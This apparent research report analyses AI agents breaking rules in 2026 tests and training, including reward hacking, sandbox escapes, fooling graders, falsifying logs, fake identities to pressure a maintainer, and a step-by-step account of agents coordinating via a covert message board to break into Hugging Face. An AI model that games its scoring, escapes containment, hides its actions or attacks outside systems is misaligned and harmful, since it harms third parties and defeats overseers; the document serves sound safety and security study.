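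Human review can be improved. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect the exact changes to files are less likely to let through several of the riskiest types of action, including destructive commands. The *Singapore Consensus* reports Microsoft's view that people should see only the uncertain or high-impact actions. It also cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let agents proceed automatically more often but also interrupt them more often. Users may therefore be supervising agents more than a low rate of manual approval suggests.

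An operator can also forbid an action outright, so people don't have to decide whether to allow it. In Yan's experiment, some participants could write standing rules, and the "never" rules blocked every extra action they covered. But people chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, so they could still be persuaded later. In a separate test, the software that sorted tools into categories missed 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. An AI looking for the nearest unblocked strategy could use one of those tools without inventing a new kind of attack.

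### Small gains may not add up to lasting power

Getting a purchase approved or a bad code change accepted gives an AI far less power than controlling a company, let alone a country. Relying on many small deceptions also gives defenders many chances to catch one. If each harmful code change has a 70% chance of getting through, as in the earlier example, the chance that all of them get through is 34% for three changes and less than 3% for ten. An operator who catches any of them can revoke the AI's access and investigate the rest.

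One reply is that an AI may need to succeed only once, if it gains something lasting, such as an administrator's account or a copy of itself on a server nobody monitors. Another is that many of the steps in Christiano's and Kulveit's accounts involve no deception that a defender could catch. People hand over the work because the AI does it well, and each decision looks reasonable to whoever makes it.

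These decisions may become hard to reverse. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared mass delegation to hiring 100 billion employees. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, the system could stop them from changing course, and most of the "people" doing anything in the world wouldn't want the change. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies profiting from AI could use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which would weaken the institutions that might otherwise intervene.

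The argument depends on delegation continuing for a long time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two gradual scenarios including Kulveit's, points out that such scenarios assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. If unemployment or political conflict interrupted that progress, people might regain some control before the loss became permanent.

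Karnofsky also doubts that gradual social harms would be enough to bring down civilization. He believes it is robust because it has come through world wars and drastic changes in how people live without seeming close to collapse. He therefore worries less about unemployment or propaganda than about AIs that deliberately coordinate to defeat humanity, which in his account would have to secure their own computers, money and eventually weapons. Trust and permissions could help them start, but would be enough to defeat humanity only if people had already put AIs in charge of the factories, servers and armies. Deleting one company's records, by contrast, may take a single command that somebody approves without reading.

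## Checking how AI agents break rules in training and tests

Trust and permissions determine which paths are open to an AI agent, and records from training and testing give some evidence about which ones agents take. Developers give an agent a goal, often leave several paths to it open by accident, and keep a transcript of what happens.

Much of this evidence concerns reward hacking, or cheating for a high score. Nobody tells the agent how to cheat, so reward hacking is a better guide to what an AI would choose than crimes committed by people using AI. The evidence is also less skewed than breach records, because a transcript exists even if the attempt failed or nobody noticed it at the time.

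These transcripts are a poor guide to what an AI with lasting aims would do. An agent that cheats may want nothing beyond a good score on the current task. If its developers catch it, it usually loses only that score, so L in the choice rule is close to zero and the agent has little reason to choose a method that is harder to detect. Most of the 2026 evidence also comes from security tests, which tell the agent to break into something.

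The behavior can also be easy to change. OpenAI tested how often its models compromise off-limits systems during a security exercise, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the models run with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial product. An AI with a lasting aim of its own presumably wouldn't give it up because of such instructions.

### OpenAI's review of its training runs

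After its agents broke into Hugging Face to look for test answers, OpenAI reviewed millions of runs to find the source of the behavior, and published the results in August 2026. Many of the runs came from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Successful cheating therefore becomes more common unless somebody notices it.

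The vast majority of the cheating was mundane. OpenAI found that agents usually got answers from public websites or from version history, the record programmers keep of earlier versions of their code. Neither method requires breaking into a system. People often want a capable agent to find shortcuts like these, which makes it hard to distinguish acceptable shortcuts from cheating during training.

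Two cases went further. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it. The agent could send test inputs to the hidden original and compare the outputs with those of its own version. It found a flaw that let it write files into the original's environment, used the flaw to access the original, and copied it into its submission. The copy earned a reward, so training reinforced this behavior.

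Another task told an agent to publish a post on a social media site running on the local machine, and to make the post's "updated" time exactly noon on April 22, 2025. The site had no control for setting the time. The agent found that its browser had root privileges, which give full administrator power over the machine. It used the browser to overwrite the settings that determine who may act as an administrator, gave itself root access, and then changed the time. This didn't require an unknown weakness, because someone had given the browser far more permission than it needed.

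OpenAI also measured how often agents probed infrastructure outside their task during part of a training run that contributed to the main model behind the Hugging Face intrusion. The rate rose as training went on. Probing was especially common when the expected tools or internet access were missing or broken. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks, but at the scale of its training it can't guarantee that every problem can be solved in the intended way.

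Some agents tried to hide their cheating. They erased or altered their message logs, put malicious code into the environment where the grading program ran, and printed text meant to mislead the grader. They stated these plans openly in their written reasoning. None of the attempts OpenAI saw to falsify the record of their actions changed the logs that graders and monitors read. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to fool human reviewers.

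OpenAI was reporting on its own models, and it knew from hindsight to look for behavior like that in the Hugging Face incident. It could more easily have missed unfamiliar kinds of cheating. It had also already fixed most of the reward hacks it had previously noticed.

### Counts from outside evaluators

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, published its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, using internal models and confidential information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. They included sandbox escapes, agents gaining more powerful permissions, fabricated results, and attempts to cover tracks. An agent can deceive a trusting reader with a fabricated result without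 exploiting any software flaw. We can't calculate a rate from the 44 incidents without the total number of runs, but they do show that the behavior isn't limited to one company.

In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

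The cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's ability almost impossible to measure. METR usually measures ability by the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. When METR discarded the runs with cheating, it had no data left for several of the long tasks, so apparently every attempt at those tasks involved cheating. METR warns that the wording of instructions can also affect cheating rates.

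*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers tests in which a model has to find a "flag", a hidden string of characters, by hacking a simulated network. The rules limit which systems it may attack. AISI used another AI model to review each run for actions outside those limits. All five models in the analysis tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. These are lower bounds, because the reviewing model may have missed some cases.

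The models searched the internet for solutions, probed the test software for leaks, and attacked systems other than the target, including the one they were running on. They often tried several of these. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's infrastructure. The attempt set off an alarm, and AISI believes it could have succeeded against a less secure design.

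Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to find such attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of a prohibited action in 40% of its cheating cases.

### Break-ins to real systems during tests

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during security exercises. It had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login. It describes no complex vulnerabilities.

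In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, it attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, an internal research model couldn't reach its target and scanned about 9,000 others until it found a weak one. It got in using SQL injection and credentials from an exposed debugging page, then stopped after identifying the system as real.

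The research model could switch from a hard target to an easy one, as a mass attacker would, only because it mistook unrelated systems for part of its exercise.

In the remaining exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions that told a fictional company's developers to install a software package that didn't exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Registering there required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number, so the model tried to get money for one. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. Its package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and the model used that company's leaked credentials to get into a database.

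Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts without finding others as severe. It also withdrew part of its July explanation, the claim that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in a way that favored continuing. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points midway through its attack and added clues that the internet was real, it acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no aims beyond the assigned task in any incident and no attempts to hide what the models had done.

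Meta reported a similar case on August 5. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports that it changed the company's internal systems. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Meta and Anthropic incidents to configuration errors, whereas OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw. The agents therefore used existing internet access when they had it and found a way around the restrictions when they didn't. This comparison is only suggestive because the incidents involved different models and tests.

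AISI also had an incident, in a test where it had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

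Unlike nearly all the agents in OpenAI's review, this agent tried to fool people. This is probably because it had to get past a person to reach its goal, whereas a program scored the agents in OpenAI's training. Even an agent with little to lose has some reason to hide what it is doing from anyone who could stop it.

### Sorting the routes by grade

Agents were using misconfigured systems in this way before 2026. OpenAI (2024) tested its o1 models on hacking exercises, one of which failed to start because of a fault. The model looked around the network and found that a misconfiguration had exposed the service controlling the exercises. After failing to repair the broken exercise, the model used the service to launch a new copy that would print the answer.

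The table applies the four grades of novelty to the routes with enough detail to judge.

| Case | Route | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Most cheating in OpenAI's training | Answers on public websites or in version history | 1 |
| Timestamp task | Browser with administrator powers | 1 |
| Hidden library | Flaw that let an agent write files next to the original | 1 or 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in METR's tests | Exploits in submissions that revealed hidden tests | 1 or 2 |
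| Anthropic's incidents | Weak passwords, open services, exposed credentials | 1 |
| | SQL injection | 1 or 2 |
| | Trust in packages from a public registry | 1 |
| AISI's incident | Fake identities and pressure on a maintainer | 1 |
| Meta's incident, way out only | Internet access left open by mistake | 1 |
| o1 in 2024 | Exposed control service | 1 |

Answers on a public website count as grade 1 here because the test's designers could have known about them and blocked access, although such answers are not a security flaw in the usual sense. The grades of the uncertain cases depend on whether anyone already knew about the particular flaw. The table omits AISI's counts of cheating because "attacking another system" could mean anything from trying an old password to exploiting a new bug.

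No route in the table reaches grade 3. This is decent evidence about what agents do when familiar weaknesses are available, but weak evidence about what they could do without them. Some of the routes also took considerable ingenuity. Mythos 5's steps toward its PyPI account were individually familiar, but a defender at the security company would hardly have expected an attack that began with a fictional company's setup instructions, so it may count as a novel combination.

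### Easy routes or rewarded routes

One explanation for these results is that agents prefer routes that take little effort. The choice rule favors a public web page over an exploit because the page has a lower C. This explanation fits most of OpenAI's findings and the basic techniques in Anthropic's incidents. If it is right, an agent in a company's network would use the most convenient leaked password.

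But agents didn't always take the easy way. Mythos 5 went to great trouble to publish its package, and the runs in Anthropic's incidents all involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In AISI's incident, some agents wrongly believed that the exercise had no permitted solution, which could explain why they went outside it. But in other runs, agents took unauthorized actions even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

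The alternative is that training rewarded whatever methods happened to work, and the agents learned to look for them. Broken tasks matter a lot here because cheating can be the only way to earn reward on them. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a working task, solves it honestly in 490, and cheats successfully in 10, so that cheating earns 2% of the rewards. If the task is impossible to solve honestly, the same 10 cheats earn all of them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that during a freeze that began in April, the company flagged over 10% of its training environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after repairs.

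Habits from training can also persist where they bring no benefit. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview, partly because the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that never mentioned one. A preference for saving effort doesn't easily explain this habit.

AISI's comparison of models supports the same conclusion. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often, and AISI concludes that training methods have a substantial influence. According to The Decoder, GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while Claude models more often got around sandbox restrictions. If effort alone determined how models cheat, we might expect models in the same tests to use similar methods, though a method that is easy for one model may be hard for another.

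The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that were vulnerable to cheating. In simulated tests afterward, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked internal and outside systems, and tampered with its own reward function. Before this training, it did nothing as severe in the cybersecurity simulations. The experiment shows that such training can produce this behavior, but not how much it contributed to any real incident, because another AI model simulated the results of every action and ordinary training contains a much smaller share of flawed environments. Anthropic also looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single cause, and the rate of biased reasoning did not rise during training.

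The trained model did more than repeat the tricks that had earned it rewards. It seems to have learned a general willingness to use whatever worked. The two explanations can therefore both be true, with training affecting whether an agent breaks the rules and the available weaknesses affecting how it does so. That would explain why the methods in the table are ordinary, since test environments and real companies are full of ordinary weaknesses.

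It also means the table may not describe later models. When developers fix the flaws they notice, training can then reward cheating only through the flaws they miss, which may be less familiar or harder to detect. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggests OpenAI would also detect more worrying tendencies. METR would be more concerned if future models showed far fewer problems, because they might have learned to evade detection.

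## Classifying the steps of the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is unusually well documented. OpenAI, whose agents carried it out, published a technical report. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), and three outside investigators analyzed about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts. We can therefore classify each step of the intrusion. The case is also informative because OpenAI closed several weaknesses partway through, and the agents had to find others.

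The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a specified flaw and has to turn that flaw into a working attack that captures a hidden flag. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access. To install software, they used JFrog's Artifactory, a store that keeps copies of public software packages and fetches new ones on request. OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, which was one of the few outside systems the agents could reach.

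### From the first notes to a second message board

OpenAI traces the agents' messages back to training runs in May. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't open. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them. The attempt failed, but the agent accidentally left a file in the store. On May 12, another agent was missing a protein database file, so it wrote a note in the store asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found notes like this the next day and added their own. OpenAI had given all of them the same credential for downloading packages. This credential also let them write messages, so they didn't need to exploit a flaw.

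By May 26, agents were reaching the internet through a server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets someone make a server send requests for them. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access.

A month later, on June 26, agents taking ExploitGym took control of the store. They found a previously unknown flaw in how Artifactory renewed access tokens and used it to become administrators. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents' continued traffic crashed the store on July 4, and OpenAI discovered only then that they had administrator access. Its staff took the store offline, removed the shared credential, blocked the vulnerable functions and started a new copy on July 6. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realize how significant the messages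 between agents were.

The repairs worked for about two days. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on July 6, but on July 8 agents reached a public web page through the new store. The same day, they started a new message board by writing messages in folder names instead of in files. Most of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the old board existed, and OpenAI thinks this training probably made the idea more obvious to them.

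This is close to what Arbital's idea of a nearest unblocked strategy predicts. When OpenAI blocked one flaw in Artifactory, the agents exploited another in the same product. They didn't need a new class of weakness, because the product had plenty of familiar ones left. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points out that the notes for JFrog's repaired version of Artifactory list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI staff.

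### From the sandbox into Hugging Face

On July 9, an agent tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, so the agent got out through Artifactory. Agents then took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without requiring a login. The application ran code for security tests, which made it a convenient base for attacking other systems.

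On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site and posted them to the message board. The credentials let the agents upload datasets as if they were ordinary users.

Hugging Face's servers process uploaded datasets so that visitors can preview them. Early on July 11, the agent that had found the credentials uploaded a dataset that pointed to files on the server itself. The server returned those files, including credentials for the production systems that serve real users. Those credentials were on the message board within half an hour.

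That afternoon, another agent used a template injection to make a worker, one of the programs that process datasets, run its commands. A template is text with blanks for software to fill in, and in this case the software executed instructions that the agent had put in one of the blanks. The flaw is closely related to the SQL injection flaw in MOVEit.

Once inside, the agents mostly used credentials and permissions they found there. A compromised worker's account could read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters (groups of servers that run as one system). In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one worker to having administrative access to several clusters. They eventually ran code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to the summary of Hugging Face's timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI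 Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to ExploitGym and a related test called CyberGym.

The attack was shrinking before Hugging Face ended it. Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. It disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible.

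On July 19, agents attacked OpenAI's own research systems. They used a published flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to take control of a server that ran the package store. In a separate run, agents found a signing key that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the store and used it to make themselves administrators again. An alert that day started OpenAI's investigation. On July 20, OpenAI sent Hugging Face some credentials it had found, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced during its own response. OpenAI blocked the test, disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. By July 25, it had stopped running the model behind most of the attack.

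### The scale of the attack

Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents on the message board between July 8 and July 13, of which about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They sent over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never found the board. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

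Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them failed. The recovered actions span about 108 hours, which averages to 163 per hour, or fewer than three per minute, and only about 25 per participating agent. The true total was probably much larger, because Hugging Face reconstructed the actions mainly from logs on the outside machine that the agents used as their base.

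### Grading the steps

The table grades each main step from 1 (a known flaw left open) to 4 (an unmodeled domain) and separately records whether the step was a novel combination.

| Date | Step | Weakness | Grade | Novel combination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 and July 8 | Message board in the package store | Shared storage that agents could write to | 1 | Yes |
| May 26 | Internet access through the store | Server-side request forgery | 1 or 2 | No |
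| June 26 | Administrator access to the store | Faulty check of access tokens | 2 | No |
| July 8–9 | Internet access after the rebuild | Another request forgery, previously unknown | 2 | No |
| July 9 | Base outside OpenAI | Public application without a login | 1 | No |
| July 10 | Access to Hugging Face accounts | 14 credentials in a public dataset | 1 | No |
| July 11 | Reading a worker's files | Unsafe handling of an uploaded dataset | 2 | No |
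| July 11 | Relay through public web services | Stolen credential, and services that open any page | 1 | Yes |
| July 11 | Running commands on workers | Template injection | 2 | No |
| July 11–12 | Control of servers and clusters | Exposed cloud credentials and overly broad access | 1 | No |
| July 12–13 | Copying private code | Stolen network and repository credentials | 1 | No |
| July 13 | Running commands in the package store | Unsafe unpacking of an uploaded package | 2 | No |
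| July 19 | Control of an OpenAI server | Published kernel flaw | 1 | No |
| July 19 | Administrator access to the store again | Signing key in readable storage | 1 | No |

Eight of the 14 steps are grade 1, five are grade 2, and one could be either. These totals depend on how finely we divide the path, since "control of servers and clusters" alone covers dozens of smaller actions, so the locations of the new flaws are more informative. On the way into Hugging Face, the agents needed new flaws to leave OpenAI's sandbox and to get from an ordinary user's account into the production servers. They used known weaknesses for almost everything between and after these two barriers.

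Human intruders often work this way too. The Equifax attackers got in through a software flaw and spread using stored passwords. Unlike those attackers, the agents had to find the flaws themselves, because nobody had published the ones at the barriers.

The table leaves out an attempt to replace a trusted test program with a modified one in the store's cache. The attempt used another previously unknown flaw of a known class, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other system ran the modified program. The table also leaves out a step on July 9 in which agents got out of their container, an isolated space for running programs, and into the virtual machine around it. OpenAI's report doesn't identify the weakness they used, so the step can't be graded.

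### Whether any step was a new class

The message board is the most plausibly new step, but it relied on an old kind of weakness, a permitted service that can carry unintended messages. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, an analysis for security staff, describes an earlier example from 2026. ChatGPT's sandbox for running code blocked ordinary web traffic but allowed the lookups that turn website names into addresses. Researchers at the company Check Point used those lookups to send data out and commands in. The analysis calls smuggling data out this way an old trick.

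OpenAI's defenders had designed the sandboxes to isolate agents that worked on separate tasks, and apparently didn't expect those agents to look for one another through the shared storage and divide up an attack. Someone who listed every weakness in the storage would have found that agents could write to it, but might have considered this harmless. The four grades classify weaknesses in a system, so they don't capture a wrong assumption about the attacker. The "novel combination" label comes closer, because the storage became dangerous only when agents used it to get help from one another.

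The relay through public web services is a clearer case of a novel combination. One service hosted a web page an agent had written. A second service, which takes screenshots of web pages, opened that page in its browser, and the browser fetched data from Hugging Face. The agent then read the data from the screenshot. OpenAI describes this as a creative use of public tools. Sending traffic through someone else's computer is an old technique, though, and each service worked as its makers intended.

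The agents also trusted one another. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in the attack, often after reading requests or results from other agents. OpenAI lists these messages among the causes of the incident because they led agents away from their assigned goals. Ordinary phishing exploits the same misplaced trust, but here an AI trusted the message. A defender who has trained every employee to distrust odd requests may not have considered that AI agents can be misled the same way.

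None of these steps is convincing evidence of a new class of weakness, but they give some support to the idea that a large group of agents can combine familiar weaknesses in ways nobody planned for.

### Why the agents left the intended route

Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 remain unsolved by any model after many internal attempts. These are 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

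Many of the unsolved tasks may be impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw, according to Wijk and colleagues. The agent that started the main board had a task like this. Its target program discarded the output of the flawed code, so no attack through that flaw could capture the flag. After seven hours of experimenting with the store, the agent posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

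OpenAI also gave agents different reasoning limits, some far above what its products allow, and found that agents with higher limits were more likely to join the board. Its models rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a task, the more they turned to forbidden methods.

But the agents didn't need to break into Hugging Face even to cheat. Within an hour of the first message on the main board, an agent had suggested how to calculate the flags from published information about the test, and another agent later confirmed that the method worked. OpenAI didn't review the transcripts when scoring, so the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the calculated flags. However, after reading the ExploitGym paper, they wrongly concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. They therefore looked for ways to fool this scorer and put a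 lot of work into making the records of their actions look legitimate.

In terms of the choice rule, the agents believed that p was close to zero for the easiest path, so they chose a much harder one. This is evidence for the concern that monitoring ordinary paths can push an AI toward less familiar ones, although in this case the monitor didn't exist. The harder path still consisted of known weaknesses and new flaws of known classes.

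Hugging Face inferred that the agents had come to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think most of them cared more about learning how the scorer worked. They had AI tools classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The tools labeled 97 of these as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Information about the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. The motive matters for predicting which systems an agent would attack, because an agent that wants information about its scorer may look in places that hold no answers.

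Many agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds, but this rarely stopped them. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but decided to continue, citing its impossible task and "peers doing it". Others held back in some ways. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune that the agent made every destructive request to the cloud systems as a simulation that changed nothing.

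In another case, an agent found email credentials and considered asking the owner of a private dataset for access. It raised the idea on the message board and dropped it when a second agent objected that this would be social engineering. The second agent had found Hugging Face's leaked credentials and uploaded the dataset that exposed the company's files, so an agent willing to exploit software objected to a very ordinary approach to a person. One example can't establish a general preference, and AISI's agent with the fake identities had no such objection. But this case does mean we can't predict an AI's path only from how much effort each option takes.

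### How the test affected the path

This was a security test, so the agents were already looking for flaws when their tasks turned out to be impossible. An agent that processes invoices might never test a package store for unknown flaws, even with the same skills. Grade 2 steps are therefore probably more common here than among AI systems doing office work. The internal model was also unusual because OpenAI had trained it to persist and to work with other agents.

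OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so the agents ran without its products' standard instructions or their filters against dangerous security work. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often a deployed agent would start such an attack, but better evidence of which paths capable agents can find once they have started.

The agents also wanted only a test score, so they could afford thousands of failures. Suppose each recovered action had a 1 in 10,000 chance of alerting a defender, independently of the others. The chance of at least one alert would be

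1 − 0.9999^17,600 ≈ 83%

Hugging Face detected this attack by connecting many small signals, though only after the agents had reached several clusters. An AI that feared discovery would therefore have to make far fewer attempts on live systems. We can't tell from the incident whether such an AI would rely more on leaked credentials or rehearse new exploits in private.

### Four readings of the same path

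The SANS Internet Storm Center concluded in July, before OpenAI's full report, that the techniques were mundane and only the autonomy was new. OpenAI emphasizes that its agents found and exploited novel vulnerabilities. As with the MOVEit flaw, the two accounts differ mostly in their labels. The Center describes "exposed credentials plus zero-days" as a familiar sequence, so it counts as mundane some of the same flaws that OpenAI counts as novel, and both descriptions fit grade 2.

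A more serious disagreement is about how capable the agents were. The SANS analysis advises readers to treat OpenAI's account as marketing until somebody corroborates it, and notes that the strongest models solve only about 10–20% of tasks on tests like ExploitGym. Hugging Face's forensic records and the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues analyzed have since confirmed the main events. OpenAI's later data also make the 10–20% figure less reassuring, because 700 of the 898 tasks (about 78%) had been solved at least once by some model. That share is a different measure from a model's usual success rate, but it is more relevant to an attacker with hundreds of agents.

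Willison goes further than OpenAI, and too far, when he takes the incident to mean that the best models, without extra safeguards, will find any exploit that exists. Hugging Face's permissions denied one GPT-5.6 agent's attempts to read cluster secrets, although other agents got such secrets elsewhere. The agents also tried to make Artifactory deliver easier versions of their test programs, but Wijk and colleagues never saw them succeed.

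Hugging Face emphasizes the volume of the agents' attempts. In the part of its timeline that skybrian reposted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, it says that the individual weaknesses were familiar and that a capable human attacker could have exploited them too. The agents tested far more paths, rebuilt their tools whenever a short-lived environment ended, and returned to earlier leads. Their successful actions were hidden among thousands of failures. This account is credible partly because it reflects badly on Hugging Face, which admits that its systems had overly broad access and credentials that lasted too long. Hugging Face's earlier *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that AI makes a broad, patient attack cheaper to run, which would lower C in the choice rule even for paths made entirely of known weaknesses.

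OpenAI puts more weight on how weaknesses combine. It warns that agents can join flaws, credentials and permissions into paths that defenders miss if they assess each weakness separately. For example, somebody reviewing only the leak of the 14 user credentials would have worried about those users' accounts, but the credentials also let agents submit datasets to a flawed program on the production servers. OpenAI still agrees that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions".

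Wijk and colleagues, who include Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, emphasize that the agents worked as a group. They think the agents reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. For instance, an agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it can't observe how the scorer then behaves. Agents got around this by leaving behind small programs that reported to the message board after their runs had ended. One report revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

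The clearest examples of such milestones come from the effort to fool the scorer. It is less clear that breaking into Hugging Face required a group. One agent found the leaked credentials and the way to read the server's files, and another was the first to run commands there. But the first of these agents was following up a request that another agent had posted, and hundreds of agents then helped to extend the attack. The investigators warn, though, that the AI tools they relied on may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. A single persistent agent could perhaps have used the same weaknesses, but it would probably have needed much longer to connect them.

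## Checking whether AI systems find new kinds of weakness

The agents that attacked Hugging Face found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and elsewhere, but they stopped searching once something worked. Developers have also told AI models to search for weaknesses as hard as they can. The results of those searches are better evidence than the attack of which kinds of weakness a misaligned AI could exploit, though they show little about which kind it would choose.

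### Flaws in software

In early 2026, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical in severity. Human experts, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real. This scale is new, since *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* credits Google's Big Sleep, an earlier AI bug-hunter, with only dozens of new flaws in open-source projects by August 2025.

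Anthropic does not sort its totals by class of weakness, so the flaws it has described are the best guide. The table combines examples from Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic's Glasswing update, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days*.

| Software | What an attacker can do | Class |
|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg, which decodes video | Make the program write outside its memory | Memory corruption |
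| FreeBSD's file server | Take full control over the network without logging in | Memory corruption |
| A program that separates customers' systems in the cloud | Write from one customer's system into the host's memory | Memory corruption |
| wolfSSL, a cryptography library | Forge the certificate of a bank's website | Faulty implementation of cryptography |
| Several web applications | Get past the login | Authentication bypass |

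All of these are new flaws of known classes, and none of the three sources reports a new class.

Some of the flaws are still very hard to spot. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and records which slice every block of the picture belongs to. It uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". But nothing limits the number of slices, so an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 of them, one of which gets the number 65,535. The program then treats an empty entry as part of that slice and writes where it shouldn't. Every human reviewer and automated testing tool had missed the mistake since it became exploitable in 2010.

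The cloud flaw shows that the best remedy for a known class of weakness, removing the whole class, can be incomplete. The program's developers had used a memory-safe language. But software that interacts with hardware has to handle raw memory somewhere, and the flaw was in one of those unprotected operations. Mythos Preview could not turn the flaw into a working exploit.

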